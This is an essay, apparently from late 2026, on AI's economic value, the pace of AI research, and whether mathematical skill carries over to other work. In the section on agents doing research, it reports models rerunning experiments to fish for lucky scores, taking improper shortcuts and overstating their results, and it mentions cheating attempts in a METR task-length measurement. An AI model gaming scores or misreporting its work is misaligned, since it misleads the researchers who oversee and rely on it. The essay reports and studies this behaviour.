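The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In his example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. The blog Conversable Economist, written by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper, reports his evidence from computing. A desktop computer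 now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average income in the United States still grows at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years.

Conversable Economist also gives Jones's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. This is far less than the solicitor's doubled output because of two assumptions that have little to do with AI. One is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is zero, it can't make up for it at all, just as extra left shoes are useless without right ones. The other is whether the people whose work AI takes over move into the remaining work.

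If tasks with a share s of spending become free and unlimited while everything else stays the same, the standard formula multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If the freed workers all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, it multiplies output by (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)). For half of all tasks, this gives:

| Elasticity | Gain if freed workers do nothing else | Gain if they all move |
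|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

Jones's 19% is what the formula gives for an elasticity of 0.2 and no movement of workers. The solicitor's case is at the top right, where every task is indispensable and all the freed time goes into the others. Korinek and colleagues, who include Jones, use an elasticity of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Above one, the limit disappears, because enough of the free tasks can make up for any lack of the others. The same AI could therefore raise output by a fifth or quadruple it, depending on the elasticity and on whether workers move to other tasks. Researchers would learn more about both by studying nurses and electricians than by studying LLMs.

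The objection is more damaging for narrower automation. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If nobody changed jobs, free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by about 0.5% at 0.2. LLMs have been most impressive at writing code, so this is roughly what LLMs would be worth if they never got good at anything else. The estimate leaves out new uses for software, which might be considerable if anyone could have a program for anything.

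But weak links don't make partial automation worthless. Automation accounts for about half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarises a talk on Jones and Tonetti's paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Jones and Tonetti also calculated that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, essentially all growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital can't explain, would have vanished. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks left to people would have held growth back.

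Tractors and payroll software were not generally intelligent, so the history of automation supports the claim that narrow machines can add a great deal of value, as long as new ones keep taking over new tasks. If LLMs stopped improving today, they would give the economy one more round of automation, and the next round would have to come from another technology.

Jones and Tonetti's model also predicts slow change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti also consider a much faster case, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), replies that growth will be at least 30% by then, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.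 They disagree largely about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks, so these economic forecasts depend on the dispute over AGI.

Many narrow systems could cover the weak links. Belova and colleagues think that a growing library of specialist models could approach the breadth of AGI without any single model being general. But they also say that LLMs reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, where people had already worked out precise concepts, and that other fields would need similar groundwork. Each field would then need its own project, and tasks that don't fit in any field would be the last to get one.

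### Economies with and without AGI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do their work at least as well as they can, and more computing power means more agents. Sytsma simulated both economies many times with different assumptions. Tool World grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than it would have without AI. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 points a year, with a median of 2.6.

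By 2045, Agent World's GDP was about 3.6 times Tool World's. A growth advantage of 3.8 points every year would produce a ratio of only about 2.1 after 20 years, and an advantage of 2.6 points a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio of 3.6 is presumably higher because some simulations had runaway growth, and some of those ended with an economy several orders of magnitude larger. The typical benefit of AGI in this model is therefore much smaller than the average, a good part of which comes from a few simulations with explosive growth.

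Much of the gap also comes from how Sytsma defined the two worlds, as he acknowledges. The number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. He assumes that Agent World has made its agents safe and that the transition costs nothing. The LLM agents of 2026 fit neither world, since they complete whole tasks without help but can't take over most jobs. His model does show that both halves of the value argument can be true at once. An extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year makes an economy about 4% larger after 20 years. For an economy the size of America's today, that is over $1 trillion a year from tools alone, which is still a tiny fraction of what AGI would add.

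Writing for the Anthropic Institute in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues modelled a shorter period. In their three scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median answers were close to the middle scenario. The survey is a useful record of what people expect, but the public has no special knowledge of how fast LLMs will improve.

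In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5% lower than they would have been, wages in all other jobs end up 34% higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The weak links, the tasks that AI can't do, become scarcer and better paid, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician.

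AI that does almost half of cognitive work and no physical work does not do most economically valuable work. Even the extreme scenario therefore falls short of AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, if we go by the work AI actually performs. This doesn't quite prove that such growth is possible without AGI, because AI might be capable of all the work but not yet be in use everywhere. But it does suggest that value rises with the range of tasks AI takes on, with no special change at the point where someone would call it AGI. Jones is right that breadth matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AGI is not a milestone.

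Nadella wanted to judge AI by growth of 7% or 10% a year instead of by AGI. Tool World falls far short of that, and Sytsma puts Agent World's average growth at only 4% to 6%. In these two studies, only Korinek's extreme case and Agent World's explosive runs clearly reach Nadella's figures. If those figures are the standard for success, the value of AI depends heavily on how close it gets to AGI, though not on whether anyone announces AGI.

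### Profit and benefit

Huang's standard of "profitable tokens" has a different problem, which is that scams are profitable too, as TechRadar points out. An LLM that clones a relative's voice and persuades someone to send money is useful to the scammer, and the developer gets paid for the tokens. TechRadar's other example is a company that replaces its staff with a model that is 30% as good at 10% of the price. The company saves 90% of its staff costs while its customers get much worse service, and if they can't easily leave, it keeps most of the saving. An economist who multiplied tasks by cost savings would count this as a gain unless they also adjusted for the fall in quality.

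Some honest uses have the same weakness. If both sides in a lawsuit use LLMs to file twice as many documents, each may have good reason to pay for the service, even though the case may end the same way it would have without it. Revenue shows that customers expect to gain, but not that their gain is larger than someone else's loss.

Revenue can also understate the value of language models. Korinek and colleagues leave out the value people get from using AI at home, most of which never appears in GDP. A parent who gets a free, correct explanation of a school form benefits even though nobody has sold anything. Conversable Economist suggests that better health from AI-assisted research might matter more to people than any effect on growth. A few more healthy years would be worth far more to most patients than the price of the drug that provided them.

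Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. A model that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it were no good at the thousands of other tasks that keep them running. If he is right, a narrow but powerful model could cause some of the serious harms that people associate with AGI long before it produced most of the wealth.

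## Whether progress will continue, and whether AI can find the missing pieces itself

If the value of AI depends on how much of people's work it can take over, whether the models keep improving matters a great deal. Developers could keep adding data, computing power and reinforcement learning, as they have so far. LLMs could also lead to AGI indirectly, by helping researchers invent whatever LLMs lack.

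### Text and computing power

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, though the true number could be from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for low-quality text and for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. They forecast that developers would start training on all of this text between 2026 and 2032.

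That period has begun, but the leading developers rarely publish how much text they use, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast has come true. Any shortage of text did not stop OpenAI's pretraining from improving again in 2026.

Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. If the scaling law holds that far, its reducible loss would be 80% to 85% lower than Chinchilla's, depending on the constants used in the law. So the internet probably has enough text for most of the improvement that this kind of pretraining can bring. The rest may still matter, because small drops in loss have come with large gains in ability.

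Computing power might last slightly longer than public text. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, found in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They thought chip factories and power supplies could support this growth until 2030, when a single run might use 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the model with 15 trillion parameters would need about 2.7 × 10^28. If computation kept growing fourfold a year, developers would run short of public text about a year and a half before they reached the 2030 limit on computing power.

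Developers can add synthetic data, which is training text that models write. A model that trains on its own unfiltered writing mostly learns its own habits and mistakes, so developers need a way to separate the good output from the bad. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test suite can do this, and developers can make as much correct material as they can pay for. No comparable check exists for advice on a divorce or on managing a difficult employee. Synthetic data therefore relieves the data shortage most in the subjects where models are already strongest.

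### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning also produces its own data, since the model writes every attempt that it learns from. Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that this is a very expensive way to learn. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

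bits of information. That is one bit if the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.08 bits if it succeeds one time in a hundred. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens to earn that one bit. In pretraining, every token provides information, nearly three bits of it at Chinchilla's level of loss.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most of the information in ordinary text is chance wording that no model could learn to predict, whereas the single bit shows whether a whole line of reasoning worked. But in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used charts that OpenAI published with o1 to show that reinforcement learning is also inefficient in practice. Raising the score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more computing power if the model reasoned for longer, and about 10,000 times more if the improvement came from additional reinforcement learning.

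Developers could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning at first because they were spending almost nothing on it. In October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, noted that the year's gains on hard mathematics and science questions had "come about largely without the need for larger training runs". Such increases are probably no longer cheap. If reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, using ten times as much of it makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

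For a while, the results also looked disappointing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that much more reinforcement learning might let models handle eight-hour software tasks by August 2025. Instead, the length of task they could handle was doubling about every 135 days, without any very large jumps, and GPT-5 reached about three hours. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is two doublings, but the margin of error on the second figure is so wide that the true pace could have been much slower.

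Ord's charts show the resources needed to get better results from one method. They can't show how quickly researchers will find better methods. Finding better methods seems to have mattered more in 2026, and AI may now be helping researchers do it.

### Faster engineering and better ideas

An AI research project starts with an idea, such as a new way for a model to keep what it learned last week. Someone then has to code the idea, run the experiment on many chips, work out whether a better score came from the idea or from luck, and decide what to try next. LLM agents are clearly good at the coding, but that doesn't make them good at choosing what is worth coding. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI that he is very confident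 AI will keep making huge improvements in engineering, but he concedes that there is little evidence of paradigm-shifting insights.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas a year, and each has one chance in 1,000 of being the missing piece. The laboratory has about a 10% chance of finding it that year. If AI agents let it test 400 ideas, the chance rises to about 33%. A researcher who picked better ideas, each with one chance in 250, would raise the chance just as much with only 100 tests. But if nobody, human or machine, proposes the right idea, the chance is zero however many ideas the laboratory tests.

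More tests also need more chips. A simple model by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, is

speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, from people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone makes progress only 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed of progress without more chips, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. Agents also run on chips. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as thezvi, in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, quotes, and some of that power could otherwise have run experiments.

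Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let agents run many experiments to improve the training of a small model. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that the changes that worked were mostly small adjustments to existing settings. One was a new random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. A lucky seed raises the score without showing how to train models better. Karpathy did not consider the work ground-breaking research, at least not yet. Much of the progress in LLMs has come from accumulating small adjustments, but they are unlikely to produce continual learning.

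### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

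The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When models from all developers are included, the speedup is 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

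METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power for training does not explain it. Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the computing power for experiments, which a company has good reason to increase when its researchers work faster. If labour and chips both double, progress doubles, but the labour alone would have produced only 46% of the increase. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share at less than half. The figure depends partly on how credit is assigned, because one could also credit AI with making the extra chips worth buying. The distinction between labour and chips still matters for forecasts, since a company can copy an agent in seconds but needs years to build a data centre.

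Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast even without more chips, about twice the speedup METR estimated. So either the staff overestimate the help they get, or AI mostly speeds up work that wasn't holding research back. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

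Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as useful and concise as the old. That assumption is doubtful, because agents can write far more code than a task needs.

A small experiment avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is much better evidence than a poll, but the task is pure engineering, and anyone can tell whether an idea worked by timing the script.

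Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That may well be true, but outsiders have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

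There is some reason to trust METR more than Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

Two of METR's findings matter more than the headline number for whether AI can find the missing pieces itself. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and is not confident. It also found that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. The speedup at Anthropic so far has come mainly from AI assisting people who decide what to look for.

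### Agents working on their own

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do without those people. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had access to the internet.

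On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and after Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains from improper shortcuts, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups overstated the size and originality of their results. A human researcher would have had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

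Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still failed to match it, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method. However, this was a single task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis and colleagues set a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the questions, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Two papers are a very small sample. The authors may have been hard on rivals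 to their own work, but they were also the people most likely to notice a plausible answer that missed the point. Most earlier tests used narrow tasks with easily verified answers, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, and those tests had encouraged people to think that full automation was close.

Agents do much better when they have a reliable score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and looked at the score. A separate program disqualified methods that damaged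 the model's general abilities, and tested the best ones on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The leading method did better than the untreated model on that benchmark in all ten cases.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, excluding chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the result shows that cheap trial and error can beat an expert's untested idea.

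The different standards of comparison probably explain why agents succeeded in one study and failed in the other, since both this study and Epoch's gave them a score. Chen's agents had to improve small models that nobody had yet treated for the problem, and each attempt took half an hour. Epoch's agents had to improve on a strong existing method in an area where many researchers were already looking for improvements.

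Without a score, someone has to judge whether the work is any good, and poor judgement is particularly dangerous in safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a system was safe when it wasn't. A wrong idea about continual learning is less of a problem, because people would notice that the model still forgot things.

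Some of the missing pieces could be scored, and thousands of AI agents could then try to improve the scores. For example, a test could measure how much a model remembers after a month of work, or how many examples it needs to learn a new job. It is harder to see how this would work for the kind of invention that Hassabis wants, since nobody can write grading criteria for a theory that doesn't exist yet.

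### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks agents will soon overcome these weaknesses. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

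METR's assessment did most to change their minds. They take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this a probability of less than 4%. One can get roughly the same number by multiplying the increase in speed by AI's share of it:

AI's effect = 1 + share × (overall speed − 1)

The result depends heavily on both inputs:

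| Overall speed | If AI's share is 80% | If AI's share is 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 1.8 |

A figure of 1.2 would be much less of a surprise, and would justify a much smaller change in the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues reach their dates in several ways. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. A simpler projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September. Extrapolating Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. These estimates are close together, but most of them depend on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Research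 taste is also the ability with the weakest direct evidence.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that forecasts like this one extrapolate from tidy benchmarks. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that agents there handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index.

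Benchmark results are also becoming hard to interpret. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR put the model's task length at 11 hours if it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it accepted them. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, even thezvi, who finds the trend alarming, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That estimate seems easier to defend than "likely". The evidence that AI speeds up engineering is strong, and a laboratory that can test several times as many ideas has a better chance of finding a missing piece. But the forecast depends on agents getting good at choosing ideas within about a year, and the tests from 2026 show little sign of that.

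The forecast may also be circular. Good research taste comes partly from years of seeing which experiments fail, and agents with frozen weights can keep that experience only in their notes. Agents might invent continual learning if notes are enough, but otherwise people may have to invent it first.

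## Whether skill in mathematics and code carries over to other work

LLM agents have improved fastest at work that a program can check. If that skill carries over to other work, developers may already have most of what they need to build AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. If it doesn't, LLMs could be far better than any person at mathematics and programming and still be poor at work such as running a school.

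### Why proofs and programs suit reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a long training run can involve millions of attempts. People can't mark that many essays, but a proof checker or test suite can mark any number of proofs or programs to the same standard.

The verdicts also have to be right, especially on hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's proofs are correct, and the checker accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones. About five in six rewards then go to wrong proofs, so training mostly teaches the model to write wrong proofs that pass. If the checker accepts only 0.1% of the wrong proofs, about 10 get through and about 90% of the rewards go to correct proofs, but hardly anyone could mark business plans that reliably.

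Lean comes close to this standard. Its kernel, a small piece of code, checks every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people recently found faults of this kind in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs. Test suites fall further short of the standard, because a program can pass every test and still do something the customer didn't want.

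### Six months of proofs

In October 2025 an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open Erdős problems, but it had found them in the existing literature, as Marcus recounts in *Erdosgate*. By 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model had produced a real result by disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n.

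In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). On 8 September, OpenAI announced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. People were already close to solving it, and the mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone had expected it to be the next of the seven solved (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, and on 20 November Alpöge published his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

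The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread out very regularly. A number near x has roughly a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by no more than about √x. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved a weaker version, which allows an error of about x^(7/8). There are about 10^38 primes below 10^40. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the weaker result allows an error of 10^35 in that count, and the full one only 10^20. So the proof was an enormous advance, but AI had been making progress on the problem for some weeks.

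Alpöge and Claude worked on it for about six weeks. In a letter quoted by the blogger Zvi, Alpöge says that he had them combine two ideas from a simpler version of the problem, and that he found the right setting for this. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. One step uses a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be. Alpöge also says he knows little about automorphic forms, the field on which the proof rests, CzechCrunch reports. But he has much more mathematical training than an ordinary user. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and after leaving Harvard he told an interviewer that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

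Few people expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus expected it in 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, had suggested in October that people and AI might manage it by 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

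Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and Amodei's forecast that AI would replace software developers by January 2027 looks much too bold. Both mistakes make sense if AI can be much better at tasks whose results can be checked than at doing a whole job.

### Whether the Riemann proof shows general ability

Marcus responded to the proof on 22 November in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis...*. He stressed the role of Alpöge's guidance, and of Lean and its library of existing proofs. He compared the result to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

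Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, likened Alpöge and the model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Giving the same model to a mathematician who knew less about the problem, or letting it work alone, could show how much the guidance mattered. OpenAI's October release suggests that guidance as good as Alpöge's isn't always necessary, because it is hard to believe that each of the 706 results had it.

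Every mathematician builds on other people's theorems, so Claude's reliance on a library of computer-checked mathematics is a weak reason to deny it credit. It is a stronger reason to doubt that the skill carries over to work such as managing a hotel, because nobody has written down what is known about that work in a form that a computer can check.

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion even though it could do nothing but play chess. People used to think that this would require general intelligence, and they could be making the same mistake about mathematics. The comparison fails in one respect, because Claude also writes programs and answers letters. But *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

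Elon Musk said that the proof showed superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere without human help, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot can do what an eight-year-old can. NDTV (2026) also quotes responses to LeCun, including that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training and that robotaxis already carry paying passengers. LeCun's reply is a good objection to Musk's claim, since superintelligence ought to include the ability to drive. It is much weaker evidence about whether skill in mathematics carries over to office work, because self-driving cars don't run on Claude and a person who can't drive may still be an excellent accountant.

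Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated caution about AI, drew a much more alarming conclusion. He wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes AI research. That would cover a great deal of work, but not work that nobody can definitely test. Yudkowsky and Marcus therefore roughly agree that the methods are limited to work that can be tested, but disagree about how much work that includes.

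### Explaining the proof

Part of a mathematician's job is to explain a result so that other people can use it, and that part has no automatic check. The attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own mathematics, told NPR that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it taught the field much.

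Tao compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want a proof to give them ideas they can grasp and share, and that formal code doesn't do this. Someone can disagree with them about what "proof" should mean and still find the pattern telling. The model found the proof when Lean could check every attempt, but it failed to explain the proof, a task where nothing could check its attempts.

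But the proof is only two weeks old, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively. People have also taken years to digest long proofs by other people. If a model could turn the 17 million lines into a hundred pages that a number theorist could teach from, that would be better evidence of broad ability than proving another famous theorem.

### Work that people have to judge

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as architectural drawings, animations and games. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's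 GPT-6 Astra.

That is very fast progress on work that has no proof checker, and it shows that LLMs improve at more than mathematics and code. But it doesn't show that skill in those fields carried over. Developers may have trained the models on similar projects, with people or other models as judges, and the scores alone can't be used to distinguish the effect of that training from a general improvement in reasoning. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that reasoning isn't the whole explanation. Both are very strong reasoners, but one completed about twice as many projects as the other, and even the better one failed at nearly six out of ten.

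Astra's other results were also mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on an Artificial Analysis index of many tests, the same as the model it replaced. Its rating for long pieces of knowledge work rose by about 80 Elo points, while its rating on tasks weighted by economic importance fell by about as much. A gap of 80 Elo points means that the higher-rated side wins about 61% of the time. If better reasoning carried over evenly, both ratings should have risen.

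Medicine looks like a very different kind of work from mathematics. Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they gave a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
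| More typical emergencies | 80% | 47% |

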